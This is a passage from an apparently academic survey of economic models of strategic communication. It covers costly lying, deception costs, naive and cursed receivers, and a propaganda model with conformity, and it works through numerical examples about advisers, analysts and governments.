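The ceiling on claims causes the trouble. If advisers could write 1.1 even though ability stops at 1, the officer could recover every ability in this example. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, finds something similar when senders pay for departing from a private standard, such as an analyst's own valuation model, instead of from the state. With bounded states but no limit on reports, receivers can come close to learning everything. If reports have a limit, senders may still bunch at the ends of the scale,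 but the gap in the middle disappears because people with different private standards find different reports easy to make.

An adviser might try to avoid the cost of lying by being vague. Kartik considers this in an extension where the adviser always wants to seem as good as possible and a vague claim costs nothing if it includes the truth. In the equilibrium he constructs, the officer treats "between 0.6 and 1" as if the adviser had said 0.6. The adviser therefore gains nothing from being vague and inflates his claims as before.

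### When lying is almost free

With a ceiling, cheaper lies mean that the officer learns less. Suppose b is 0.5, so large that cheap talk would tell her nothing. Kartik's conditions then give these results:

| Cost of lying, k | Share of students whose exact ability she learns |
|---|---|
| 10 | 92% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.25 or less | None |

In the last row, every adviser makes the highest possible claim and the officer learns nothing at all.

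If the bias is smaller, advisers can still convey some information even though they all make the same literal claim. Kartik assumes there are several ways to say the same thing. A company might report a given profit figure with any of several explanations, and choosing between them costs nothing. When b is 0.1 and k is 0.0075 or less, there is an equilibrium in which every adviser claims 1, which makes the number uninformative, and uses the accompanying comments as cheap talk to convey whether ability is above or below 0.3.

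With no upper limit on messages, the adviser exaggerates more when lying is less costly. For a student of ability 1, with b also equal to 1, reducing k from 1 to 0.01 raises the adviser's message from 1.84 to about 14.5 and the total cost of his lie from 0.71 to 1.82. The officer still works out that the student's ability is 1. If lying has no cost at all, however, messages no longer reveal ability in this way, and the game becomes cheap talk.

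This jump makes the prediction hard to take literally for very small costs. The prediction requires the officer to know b/k precisely and everyone to accept a claim more than fourteen times the true value.

### Paying for the words or for the false belief

Lying can be costly for several reasons. Kartik mentions the time a manager spends falsifying the numbers, the fine a taxpayer risks if an audit uncovers a false return, and people's dislike of lying. The cost is also higher for financial analysts whose pay depends more on accurate recommendations. The possibility that a receiver will take the message literally can act like a cost of lying.

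Measuring a lie by comparing the document with the facts makes sense for forged accounts and audited tax returns. It is less clearly the right measure for guilt, because an adviser who adds the customary praise, knowing that the officer will subtract it, might not feel guilty. Kartik acknowledges that guilt may depend on how the receiver interprets the message, but leaves this for future research.

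In *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023), the cost of a lie depends entirely on the false belief it causes. If Alice and Bob are standing outside at midday and she tells him it is midnight, he won't believe her, so her lie has no cost. A sender incurs a cost only if he departs from the message that the receiver expects him to send in that state, and the cost rises with the gap between the belief he causes and the one he should have caused.

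The two kinds of cost can favor different reports. For the student of ability 1.40, the adviser bears a cost for writing the expected 2.30 only if the cost comes from writing something false, and for writing the true 1.40 only if it comes from causing a false belief.

Eilat and Neeman illustrate their idea with a yes-or-no decision. In an admissions version, one student in three is strong, and the officer admits any student she thinks is at least 50% likely to be strong. The adviser wants every student admitted. If deception is free, she ignores him and admits nobody. If it costs him an amount equal to the error in her belief, he can credibly reveal who is strong, because passing off a weak student as strong would gain him 1 and cost him 1. One-third of students get in. If deception is infinitely costly, he can commit to praising every strong student and half of the weak ones, as in Bayesian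 persuasion, and two-thirds get in. A higher cost of deception helps the adviser because it makes him more believable.

They also apply the idea to the model with ability between 0 and 1, with a cost of α times the error in the officer's estimate. If she expects the truth and the adviser exaggerates by d, he gains 2bd − d² and incurs a cost of αd, so he never wants to exaggerate if α is at least 2b. If α is smaller, the best he can do is report a range, as in cheap talk with a bias of b − α/2. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.1, for instance, he can divide students into three groups instead of the two possible when α = 0, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47.

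In this version, the sender fully reveals the truth only if even tiny deceptions have a cost proportional to their size. If the cost were αd², a small enough exaggeration would always be worthwhile, because as the exaggeration shrinks, its benefit would fall more slowly than its cost. Bertomeu and Cheynel use a squared deception cost and find that, without any lying cost, the sender can again convey only ranges.

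A cost based on beliefs can explain why people communicate honestly, but not why letters of recommendation are so flattering. Messages in Eilat and Neeman's model have no literal meaning, so there is nothing to inflate. Their sender never deceives anyone in equilibrium, so he never incurs the cost, whereas Kartik's adviser incurs one for almost every letter he writes. For padded letters and doctored accounts, a cost of departing from the literal truth seems the more useful assumption.

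The law uses both standards. As Bertomeu and Cheynel point out, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can penalize a company for a material misstatement without showing that investors relied on it, while damages at trial usually depend on whether the misstatement caused a loss. In their model, the available words describe the truth imperfectly, and the sender can reveal nearly everything at the lowest cost when penalties for deception are very high and some literal untruth is tolerated. If the authorities can also punish statements that are both untrue and misleading more heavily, and lies that fool nobody more lightly, the sender's expected cost can fall almost to zero.

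## What credulity is and what it does to a sender's message

A sender who is harmed by lying stops exaggerating when a bigger lie would hurt him more than it helps. Kartik and colleagues also solve a version in which lying does the sender no direct harm but some readers believe what they read. The sender still exaggerates only up to a definite point, and in one case he gets exactly the outcome he wants.

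Economists have modelled several different mistakes as credulity or naivety, and a sender can profit from only some of them.

### Ways to misread a letter

Suppose students' abilities average 3, every adviser adds 4 to his student's true ability when rating it, and an officer reads a letter with a rating of 9. A sophisticated officer subtracts 4 and estimates the student's ability at 5.

A fully naive officer, as Kartik and colleagues use the term, takes the letter literally and puts the student at 9. A partially naive one suspects some exaggeration but doesn't work out how much the adviser would add, so she might subtract only 1. The paper's definition requires only that her estimate rise with the message and never exceed it. An officer who subtracts 6 also fits it, although she is too suspicious rather than too trusting.

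Another officer might know how much a dishonest adviser adds but not whether this one can add anything. The citizens in Little's propaganda model are similarly unsure whether their government can manipulate the public signal. If the officer still gives even odds, after reading the letter, that the adviser could only write the truth, she averages 9 (he could only write the truth) and 5 (he could add to it) and gets 7.

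Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, describe a different mistake. A cursed player correctly predicts how often other people take each action, but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. A fully cursed player, as Miettinen (2009) explains, sees no connection between what others do and what they know. A cursed player's belief is a weighted average of her initial belief and the belief Bayes' rule would give her, with weight χ on her initial belief. An officer with a χ of one half averages 5 and 3 and puts the student at 4.

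| Officer | Letter says 9 (true ability 5) | Letter says 5 (true ability 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 |
| Takes the letter literally | 9 | 5 |
| Subtracts only 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Gives even odds that the adviser can't inflate | 7 | 3 |
| Half cursed | 4 | 2 |

The cursed officer underrates the strong student and overrates the weak one because she learns too little from both letters. Her estimates still average 3 across all students, so she is no more generous on average than a sophisticated officer. If she were fully cursed, she would ignore the letter, and no adviser would have a reason to inflate it. Eyster and Rabin find that full cursedness rules out costly signalling, while milder cursedness can eliminate or create it.

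Cursed people can still lose money, even when nobody lies to them. In one of Eyster and Rabin's examples, the buyer and seller of a used car announce simultaneously whether they will trade at $1,000. Half the cars are lemons, which are worth nothing, and the rest are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller agrees only if the car is a lemon. A cursed buyer thinks a car the seller agrees to sell is good with probability χ/2, which makes it worth $1,500χ to her. If χ is above two-thirds, she agrees to buy, and any car she gets is a lemon.

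Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, argue that people neglect what they could learn from hypothetical events but draw the right conclusions from events they observe. The car buyer has to imagine what the seller's agreement would mean, whereas an officer reading a letter has already observed it, so on this theory she would interpret it correctly. Believing inflated letters would then be a separate mistake from cursedness.

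### Reasoning a fixed number of steps

Some people expect lies but misjudge how far ahead the other side thinks. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models the Allies' pretence in 1944 that they would land at Calais rather than Normandy. An attacker sends a free message about where he will land, and then both sides choose a place. Unlike an adviser's letter, the message is about an intention rather than a fact.

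A credulous defender believes the message. A wily attacker assumes that she is credulous, so he lies. A skeptical defender assumes that he is wily, so she guards the place he didn't name. At the next step, the attacker tells the truth to fool the skeptic, and a defender who expects this believes the message again. Defenders who think further ahead therefore don't get steadily better at reading messages, but alternate between believing the message and believing the opposite. Neither habit resembles subtracting too little from the message.

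Crawford adds sophisticated players, who know how common each type is. A sophisticated attacker sends whichever message fools the larger group of defenders. Suppose a surprise landing is worth 1.4 times as much at Calais as at Normandy, and believers outnumber skeptics, and liars outnumber truth-tellers, by three to one. If believers make up less than 58 percent of defenders and sophisticated players less than 26 percent of attackers, the sophisticated attacker names Calais and lands at Normandy. A sophisticated defender isn't fooled but still guards Calais, because the unsophisticated attackers all land there and a surprise there would hurt her more. If believers make up more than 58 percent of defenders, the sophisticated attacker does better to name Normandy and land at Calais.

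### Trust that is not credulous

An officer who takes letters literally makes no mistake if advisers tell the truth. An officer who is unsure whether an adviser is honest isn't credulous either, as long as she judges the chance of honesty correctly. By Bayes plausibility, her estimates will still be right on average, while a credulous officer's are too high.

Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, studies a model in which the sender might be honest and the receiver might be naive. A strategic receiver has to allow for both possibilities, and she may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action.

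For example, suppose ability is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Half of advisers always tell the truth, and the other half always claim 10 to make their students look as good as possible. A letter that says 9 must come from an honest adviser, so a sophisticated officer believes it. A letter that says 10 comes from a dishonest adviser ten times in eleven, so she estimates that student's ability at only 5.9.

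A dishonest adviser who wrote only to sophisticated officers would switch from claiming 10 to claiming 9. But if four-fifths of officers are naive, claiming 10 gets him an average estimate of about 9.2, so he keeps claiming 10. Across all students, the sophisticated officers' estimates average 5.5, the true average, while the naive officers' estimates average 7.75.

Kartik and colleagues compare their model with one by Morgan and Stocken, in which only the analyst knows whether he is biased. Both models can explain why biased analysts make more optimistic recommendations than unbiased ones. With credulous readers, Kartik and colleagues' model can also explain why recommendations are too optimistic on average.

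### A forecast for a partly naive market

Suppose a financial analyst knows that a share is worth x dollars and publishes a forecast, m, to the whole market. He wants investors' average valuation to be x + b, and his loss is the square of the gap between their average valuation and that target. The forecast he chooses does not otherwise affect his loss. A fraction α of investors take the forecast literally, and the rest are sophisticated.

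If his forecasts reveal the truth to sophisticated investors, they value the share at x while naive investors value it at m. The average is then (1 − α)x + αm. He gets what he wants when this equals x + b, which happens when

m = x + b/α

With b = 1 and α = 1/4, he forecasts x + 4. For a share worth $20, he writes $24. A quarter of investors value it at $24. The others are sophisticated and know that he adds $4, so they value it at $20. The average valuation is $21, which is what he wants.

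If everyone were sophisticated, the sender would always want to add one more dollar, as in cheap talk. With naive investors in the market, the average valuation is already $21. Adding another dollar would raise everyone's valuation by a dollar and take the average to $22, more than he wants, so a bigger lie would hurt him even though lying is free.

He lies more when fewer investors believe him, because he has to push each of them further to move the average by the same amount. This is what happens with a share worth $20 and b = 1:

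| Naive share of investors | Forecast | Naive investor's squared error | Average squared error, all investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $21 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | $22 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/4 | $24 | 16 | 4 |
| 1/10 | $30 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/100 | $120 | 10,000 | 100 |

Investors as a group are further from the truth when fewer of them are naive. The last row is hard to take literally because it would require one investor in a hundred to believe a forecast six times the true value.

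A little suspicion doesn't protect naive investors either. If they subtracted $2 from every forecast, the analyst would write $26, and they would still value the share at $24.

### A single reader who might be naive

An adviser who writes to one officer can't average over many officers. Suppose he wants her to award x + 1 and thinks there is a one in four chance that she is naive. Kartik and colleagues find an equilibrium in which he sends the same message as before, x + 4, but is much less happy with the outcome.

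A sophisticated officer awards x, which is 1 less than he wants, while a naive officer awards x + 4, which is 3 more than he wants. Adding slightly more to the letter would bring the sophisticated officer closer to his target and push the naive one further past it. The sophisticated officer is three times as likely, but the naive officer's error is three times as large, so with squared losses the two effects cancel.

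The adviser's expected loss is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 9 = 3, while the analyst with a quarter of his market naive loses nothing. Telling the truth would again leave the adviser worse off, with an expected loss of 19, because a sophisticated officer would still subtract 4 from his report. In general, his expected loss when he exaggerates as the sophisticated officer expects is b²(1/α − 1), which rises as naivety becomes less likely and reaches 9 when the chance is one in ten.

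In this version ability has no lower limit. If ability can't fall below zero, his inflation starts at b for the weakest student and rises towards b/α for stronger ones.

All of this can happen even if the officer isn't naive. Kartik and colleagues note that the sender only has to believe, perhaps wrongly, that she might be. If every officer were sophisticated but advisers put the chance of naivety at one in four, advisers would still write x + 4 in every letter, and every officer who knew what advisers believed would subtract 4. Inflated language is therefore not evidence that anyone is fooled. The analyst might find out that he was wrong, since he could see that the market valued the share at $20 rather than $21.

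### A sender who always wants more

The analyst has a target and would not want to overshoot it, whereas most candidates would like officers to think them as able as possible. In the earlier exam example with normally distributed ability and luck, such a candidate gave up m²/2 for a shift of m. He chose a shift of 1/2, and sophisticated officers corrected for it.

Suppose many officers see his score and a share α of them don't realize he had coaching. Those officers allow for luck as before but subtract nothing for coaching. He still buys a shift of 1/2, whatever α is, because the amount an officer subtracts doesn't change how much he gains from one more point.

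The credulous officers now overrate him by 1/4, which raises the average estimate by α/4. Since he spent 1/8, he benefits from the existence of coaching only when α exceeds 1/2.

| Credulous share of officers | Rise in average estimate | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | −1/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Only the officers' average underestimate of the shift matters here. The sender would gain as much if every officer subtracted half as much as she should as he would if half of them subtracted nothing and the rest subtracted the full amount.

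Credulity affects the two senders in opposite ways. When the credulous share rises from a quarter to a half, the analyst halves his exaggeration and is no better off, because he was already getting what he wanted. The candidate, whose distortion is limited by the price of coaching, distorts as much as before but gets twice as much from it.

### Scales with a top

The analyst could always name a higher price. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) study a single receiver who may be naive, in a setting where the state has an upper limit.

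Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, b is 1, and the officer is naive with probability one half. The adviser would like to add b/α, which is 2, but he can't do that for a student of ability 9 because the scale stops at 10. In Ottaviani and Squintani's equilibrium, he adds 2 for every student up to 7.6 and claims 10 for everyone above that. A sophisticated officer learns the exact ability of about three-quarters of students and awards 8.8 to the rest. If she were certain to be sophisticated, the most she could learn from cheap talk would be whether ability was above or below 3.

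Their formulas give these average squared errors for the two kinds of officer:

| Chance that the officer is naive | Students whose ability a sophisticated officer learns exactly | Sophisticated officer's error | Naive officer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 76% | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 0.53 | 11.7 |
| 0 (cheap talk) | None | 3.1 | – |

Both kinds of officer do better when naivety is more common. When all officers are naive, their error is 0.9, compared with 3.1 when all are sophisticated. Naive officers follow advice that is too high by at most 1, while sophisticated officers get only a rough hint.

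Having a few naive officers doesn't always help the group. When a quarter are naive, the average error across both kinds is about 3.3, slightly higher than when none are. The sophisticated officers gain a lot, but the naive ones lose more.

The ceiling partly protects naive officers because it limits how much the adviser can exaggerate. When a quarter of officers are naive, their squared error is 16 for students below the cutoff of 6 but averages 5.3 for students above it. With a longer scale and the same bias, sophisticated officers do better and naive ones do worse.

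These results also assume that naive officers don't believe impossible claims. If the adviser claimed 12 on a scale that stops at 10, they would treat it as 10. Ottaviani and Squintani point out that if naive officers believed the claim of 12, the adviser could reveal every ability exactly despite the limit.

If naivety is unlikely enough, there is also an equilibrium without inflation, in which the adviser reports only a rough range and names the award that a sophisticated officer would choose for it. Nobody overestimates the student on average. But this equilibrium holds only if an officer who reads a slightly lower number than usual concludes that the student is better than usual, which Ottaviani and Squintani themselves find somewhat implausible.

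Chen finds that when non-strategic senders and receivers both become very rare in her model, only the highest messages remain in use and the outcome approaches the most informative cheap-talk outcome. Kartik finds a similar concentration on the highest messages when lying costs are very small.

### Whether naive readers stay naive

A naive investor who keeps paying $24 for shares worth $20 has a strong reason to reconsider. In Kartik and colleagues' model, that reason becomes stronger as other investors learn, because the analyst exaggerates more to those who remain naive. If people learn from their losses, a small naive group should find it hard to last unless new naive investors keep replacing those who learn.

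Learning is slower when people don't see the truth afterwards. Eyster and Rabin suggest that bidders might study the bids in many earlier auctions without ever finding out what the objects were worth. They would then know how people bid but not how bids relate to value. Similarly, an officer who turns down a good student may never hear how he did. Experiments on whether experience corrects these mistakes give mixed results.

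Crawford gives another reason why unsophisticated players might survive. When sophisticated players are rare, they earn more than unsophisticated ones, so their numbers should grow. But once they are common on both sides, they choose at random in a way that removes the gains from fooling unsophisticated players. Both kinds then earn the same, so neither drives out the other. This result depends on the two sides having exactly opposed interests and needing to guess each other's moves. It does not carry over to the analyst's forecasts, where naive readers always do worse than sophisticated ones.

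To undo the analyst's inflation, sophisticated readers have to know b/α, so they need to know what fraction of investors are naive, or at least what fraction he thinks are. A forecast of $24 could mean that the stock is worth $20 and a quarter of investors are naive, or that it is worth $22 and half of them are. The problem is worst when naivety is rare. Mistaking a naive fraction of 1 percent for 2 percent would make their valuations wrong by $50. Officers reading the coached exam score don't need to know the credulous fraction, because the candidate shifts the score by 1/2 whatever it is.

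### Education or a wall

Analysts have several reasons to be too optimistic. Their bank may want to sell services to the companies they cover or earn commissions when investors trade. Company managers may also share more information with an analyst who praises them. One remedy is a "Chinese wall", a rule that separates a bank's research from its investment-banking business.

If all investors were sophisticated, the law would have little apparent reason to require this wall. The conflict of interest would make the bank's research less believable without raising valuations on average, so Kartik and colleagues argue that the bank would want to reduce the conflict without being forced to. When some investors are naive, the bank gains by fooling them and may not build the wall unless it has to. Suppose a quarter of investors are naive and a mandatory wall cuts b from 1 to 1/2. The forecast for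 the $20 share falls from $24 to $22, and naive investors overvalue it by $2 instead of $4. Sophisticated investors value it at $20 either way.

Teaching investors to be suspicious hurts those who miss the lesson. If education halves the proportion of naive investors to one-eighth, the investors who learn stop overpaying, but the forecast rises to $28 and those who are still naive now overvalue the share by $8. Ottaviani and Squintani make a similar argument about political experts, suggesting that it might be better to cut the links between experts and lobbies by setting up independent bodies than to warn the audience about biased advice.

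There is less reason to compel honesty when an adviser writes to a single reader. If there is a one in four chance that the officer is naive, he expects to lose 3 by inflating his letter. If he could publicly commit to the truth, she would award x whether or not she was naive, and he would lose only 1. He would willingly accept such a rule whenever the chance of naivety was below one half. The analyst would never accept it, because he loses nothing now and would lose 1 by being honest.

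The wall can harm sophisticated investors if they can't tell how well it works. If it cut the analyst's inflation to $2 and they kept subtracting $4, they would value the $20 share at $18.

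## How a few credulous people can move a crowd

When a quarter of investors believed the analyst's forecast, the other investors still valued the share correctly, because none of them cared what the believers thought. But a citizen at a political rally may know that the government exaggerates its achievements and still not want to be the only person who isn't clapping. Little's propaganda model includes this wish to fit in, which changes the behavior of people who see through the lie without changing their beliefs.

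### The model

A government's performance is θ, which neither the government nor its citizens know. Everyone sees a public signal,

s = θ + ωm

where m is the amount of propaganda, and ω is 1 if the government is willing and able to manipulate the signal and 0 if it isn't. The government knows ω, and so does a share 1 − ε of citizens, the informed. The remaining share, ε, don't know ω and begin by putting probability q on manipulation being possible. They are fully credulous if q is zero and partially credulous if it is higher but below one. Everyone knows ε and q. Little studies what happens when the government can in fact manipulate.

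Each citizen then chooses a level of support, a, for example by praising the government in public or working hard for the party. He wants his support to match both the government's true performance and the average support of others, ā, and he loses

λ(a − ā)² + (1 − λ)(a − θ)²

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about fitting in. With squared losses, his best choice is λ times the average support he expects plus (1 − λ) times the performance he expects. The government's payoff is still average support minus its manipulation cost, ā − c(m).

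### How far the informed go along

Suppose the credulous citizens are fully credulous, meaning that they take the signal s for the true performance θ and assume that everyone else does too. They then choose a = s = θ + m, where m is the amount of propaganda. The informed citizens subtract the propaganda they expect, which in equilibrium is the true amount, so they know θ.

Let r be the fraction of the propaganda that shows up in an informed citizen's behavior, so that he chooses θ + rm. Average support is then θ + [ε + (1 − ε)r]m. He puts weight λ on this average and the rest on θ, so

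r = λ[ε + (1 − ε)r]

which gives

r = λε / (1 − λ(1 − ε))

Little calls r the responsiveness to manipulation. The credulous have a responsiveness of 1, and the population average is ε/(1 − λ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 1/4 and λ = 3/4, the informed raise their support by 3/7 of what the government adds to the signal, and average support rises by 4/7 of it. If true performance is 50 and the government adds 7, the credulous choose 57, the informed choose 53, and average support is 54. An informed citizen has no reason to change his choice, because three-quarters of 54 plus a quarter of 50 is 53.

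Most of his response comes from following other informed people. If they all stayed at 50, average support would be 51.75 and he would choose only about 51.3. But they all reason as he does, so the average rises and each of them has a reason to go a little higher.

| Weight on fitting in, λ | Informed, when 1/4 are credulous | Everyone, when 1/4 are credulous | Informed, when 1/100 are credulous | Everyone, when 1/100 are credulous |
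|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| 3/4 | 43% | 57% | 3% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 77% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 97% | 50% | 50% |

As λ approaches 1, the informed behave more and more like the credulous, however few credulous people there are. The last two columns show how strong the wish to fit in has to be when very few people are credulous. Average support is the same as if each credulous citizen had one vote on how well the government is doing and each informed citizen had 1 − λ of a vote. If a quarter of citizens are credulous and λ = 3/4, the votes split 4 to 3 in favor of the lie. One credulous person can match ninety-nine informed people only if each informed vote counts for about a hundredth of a credulous one.

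### Why the credulous lead

Little argues that the credulous lead the informed ("the blind lead the sighted"), even though the informed know more and may be in the majority. The informed could act on what they know only by behaving differently when the government is lying, but the credulous can't adjust to that difference because they don't know whether it is lying.

Suppose the uninformed are partly credulous, and after a signal of 57 they think there is a one in five chance that the government has added 7. They then estimate performance at 55.6.

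| Support after a signal of 57 | Government can't manipulate (true performance 57) | Government added 7 (true performance 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed citizens | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Informed citizens | 56.4 | 52.4 |

The uninformed have to choose the same number in both columns, and the informed move towards that number in both. An honest government therefore gets less support than it deserves, even from people who know it is honest.

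The credulous must also care somewhat about the truth for the signal to constrain their choices. If λ were 1, citizens would care only about matching one another, and any level of support would be a best response as long as everyone else chose it. Little assumes that λ is below 1, which gives citizens a single set of best responses to each signal.

### How much propaganda the government buys

If the credulous are fully credulous, one more unit of propaganda raises everyone's support by one, since the informed, like the sophisticated officer, subtract only the amount they expect. The government therefore stops where

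c'(m) = 1

Neither ε nor λ appears in this condition, so the government buys the same amount of propaganda whether it works on almost everyone or on nobody. Likewise, the exam candidate bought the same amount of coaching no matter how many officers were credulous.

The propaganda's effectiveness does affect whether the government benefits overall. Suppose propaganda costs m²/14, so the government chooses m = 7 at a cost of 3.5. In the example with ε = 1/4 and λ = 3/4, it gains 4 in average support, for a net gain of 0.5. If citizens didn't care about fitting in, it would gain only 1.75 and would be better off in a world without propaganda. With λ = 3/4, the government breaks even when a fifth of citizens are credulous, whereas the exam candidate broke even when half of the officers were.

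It would do even better if it could commit to stopping at 4, which would gain it about 2.3 in support at a cost of about 1.1. But informed people have no more reason to believe that promise than the officer had to believe the candidate's.

Partially credulous citizens give the government a reason to manipulate less, because a very good signal makes them suspicious. Suppose performance is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Uninformed citizens initially think there is a 20% chance that the government can manipulate the signal, and they expect it to add 1 to the signal if it can. A signal of 0.5 leaves their estimate at 20%, a signal of 1.5 raises it to 40%, and a signal of 2.5 raises it to 65%.

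More propaganda than expected therefore makes the uninformed discount the signal more heavily, and the informed follow them down. The government's condition becomes

c'(m) = 1 − m × [ε/(1 − λ(1 − ε))] × (the rate at which average suspicion rises with m)

The term in square brackets is the population's responsiveness under full credulity. When it is large, propaganda gets more support, but the government also loses more support by arousing suspicion. It therefore chooses less propaganda where propaganda works better. With the same normal distribution and a cost of m²/2, the condition gives these approximate results:

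| Citizens | Propaganda | Average share that affects behavior |
|---|---|---|
| All informed | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1/4 partially credulous, λ = 0 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 1/4 partially credulous, λ = 3/4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| 1/4 partially credulous, λ close to 1 | 0.86 | 71% |

Propaganda may therefore have little effect in a country that has a lot of it. In this example, though, the amount of propaganda varies much less than its effect does.

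The result also depends on better signals being more suspicious. On average they are, for a wide class of distributions that includes the normal, as Little proves. If every level of performance were equally likely, a high signal would be no more suspicious than a low one, and the government would go back to choosing the m at which c'(m) = 1. If suspicion rises very steeply with the signal, there may be several equilibria, or none in which the government settles on a definite amount of manipulation.

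### What compliance says about belief

An observer who sees only how people behave can't tell how many of them believe the government. A population that responds to 57% of the propaganda could have 57% believers and no one who cares about fitting in, or 25% believers and λ = 3/4. Little illustrates this with the political scientist Lisa Wedeen's account of Syria under Hafez al-Assad, where people had to act as if they believed the official fictions about him but didn't have to believe them.

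He suspects that λ is higher in authoritarian countries, where people who depart from the party line risk punishment, and in societies with strong norms of conformity. But the model doesn't include police or parties, so it can't be used to work out λ for a particular country.

Answering a survey is a kind of behavior too. *Fake News, Propaganda, and Lies Can Be Pervasive* discusses a survey that showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. About 40% of Trump voters answered incorrectly when asked which inauguration had drawn the larger crowd in the photographs. When asked only which photograph showed more people, 15% gave the wrong answer, even though the photographs were in front of them. Those people were presumably expressing support for their side. This is good evidence that people say things they don't believe, but weaker evidence for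 the paper's model, because people can express support for their side without worrying about what its credulous members will do.

People might also comply out of fear. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang showed Chinese participants crude official messages in a survey experiment. The messages could worsen their opinion of the regime while making them less willing to protest. Huang argues that heavy-handed propaganda demonstrates the state's power, which doesn't require any citizens to be credulous. Behavior also differs from belief in Little's model, but there informed citizens keep the opinion they would have had anyway instead of thinking worse of the regime.

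### If people don't want to match the crowd

Setting λ to zero removes the effect on the informed. The credulous still respond fully, so average responsiveness falls to ε.

If people would rather do the opposite of what others do, the informed partly offset the response of the credulous. Little doesn't consider this case, but his formulas still work with a negative λ. With λ = −3/4 and a quarter of citizens credulous, the informed choose about 49.2 when true performance is 50 and the signal is 57, and the population's average choice rises by only 16% of the 7-point exaggeration.

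Actions are strategic complements when one person doing more makes others want to do more, and strategic substitutes when it makes them want to do less. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) found that naive people have a disproportionately large effect on the economy when actions are complements.

Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, describe an experiment in which groups of four people set prices, and each person did better by raising their price when the others raised theirs. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. Prices fell fairly quickly when the payoff tables showed real values but very slowly when they showed nominal ones, although the best reply to any average price was the same in both. A few people's confusion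 about nominal values, or other people's expectation of that confusion, was enough to slow the whole group's adjustment. Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, found that adjustment was extremely quick when actions were substitutes, meaning that each person did better by lowering their price when the others raised theirs.

The participants' expectations were also more rational when actions were substitutes, so the difference wasn't only in how much influence a fixed number of confused people had. Fehr and Tyran's earlier paper suggests this is because mistakes hurt the people who make them less when others partly copy them. In the propaganda example, a credulous citizen's loss is 16 higher than an informed citizen's. If citizens had no wish to fit in, it would be 49 higher. So by going along with the credulous, informed people also give them less reason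 to learn.

Protest decisions may be complements or substitutes. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, point out that models of protest often assume complements, while the usual collective action problem suggests substitutes, since each person would rather let others take the risk. If they are substitutes, someone who thought propaganda had kept his neighbors at home might feel more need to turn out himself.

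### If nobody knows how many people are credulous

In Little's model, the informed know exactly how many people are credulous, though they need only an estimate. The exact number would be hard to know because believers and conformists behave so similarly. The best choice for the informed depends only on the average support they expect, so if they all think the credulous share is equally likely to be zero or one half, they respond as if it were a quarter.

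The estimate can also be wrong. Suppose nobody is credulous, but everyone thinks that a quarter of the others are and that the rest share this view. Everyone then chooses 53 instead of 50, even though nobody believes the lie. If instead some people were credulous but the informed thought nobody was, the informed would stay at 50. Little reports similar results for an extension in which everyone knows about the manipulation but some people wrongly think that others don't. When the wish to fit in is strong, the mistaken people copy the believers they imagine, and everyone else copies the mistaken people.

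This mistake would be hard to sustain if people could measure average support precisely, because they would expect 54 and see 53. The mistake could last much longer if they saw only a cheering crowd.

### If the government knows its own performance

With full credulity, a government that knew θ could still choose the same propaganda, just as a candidate who knew his ability would buy the same coaching. Little finds a special case where the equilibrium is the same as in the main model, and argues that the main conclusions are unlikely to change in other cases.

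The comparison with the candidate assumes that the government values each unit of support equally, but a government that mainly wants to survive does not. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a regime and an opposition leader who both know the regime's strength and pay to shift citizens' private signals in opposite directions. Citizens take these signals at face value and decide whether to attack. Neither side spends anything when the regime is extremely strong or weak, because the outcome is nearly settled. The regime also spends nothing when it is on the brink of collapse, because a slightly smaller attack gains it nothing at that point, while the opposition still spends to bring it down. The amount of propaganda therefore depends on the regime's strength even though every citizen is credulous, and an informed citizen could no longer undo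 it by subtracting the same number every time.

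## When shifting a signal sways rational receivers

A candidate who knows his ability buys the most coaching if he is near the pass mark, so an admissions officer can't correct for coaching by subtracting the same amount from every score. Her estimates of ability can still be right on average, but Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda show that she will admit more candidates than she would if nobody could buy coaching, even though she understands exactly what the candidates are doing.

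The result requires a candidate who knows his ability, a score that also depends on luck, and an officer who can only accept or reject him.

### Coaching for a cutoff

Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the officer wants to admit anyone whose expected ability is at least 50. A place is worth 1 to every candidate. Luck shifts a score by up to 30 points, with a density that falls linearly from 1/30 at no shift to zero at 30 points in either direction. Adding e points through coaching costs e²/900, so adding 15 points costs a quarter of what a place is worth.

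Without coaching, the officer's best guess of a middling candidate's ability is his score. She sets the cutoff at 50, and half the candidates get in.

With coaching, a candidate of ability t who faces a cutoff of k chooses his expected score, m, so that

g(k − m) = c'(m − t)

Here g is the density of luck, m − t is the shift and c' is the cost of one more point. An extra point matters only if luck would otherwise leave a candidate just short of the cutoff, and g(k − m) is the chance of that. The chance is highest for candidates who expect to score close to the cutoff, so they shift their scores the most.

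The officer will turn out to choose a cutoff of 55, which leads to these choices:

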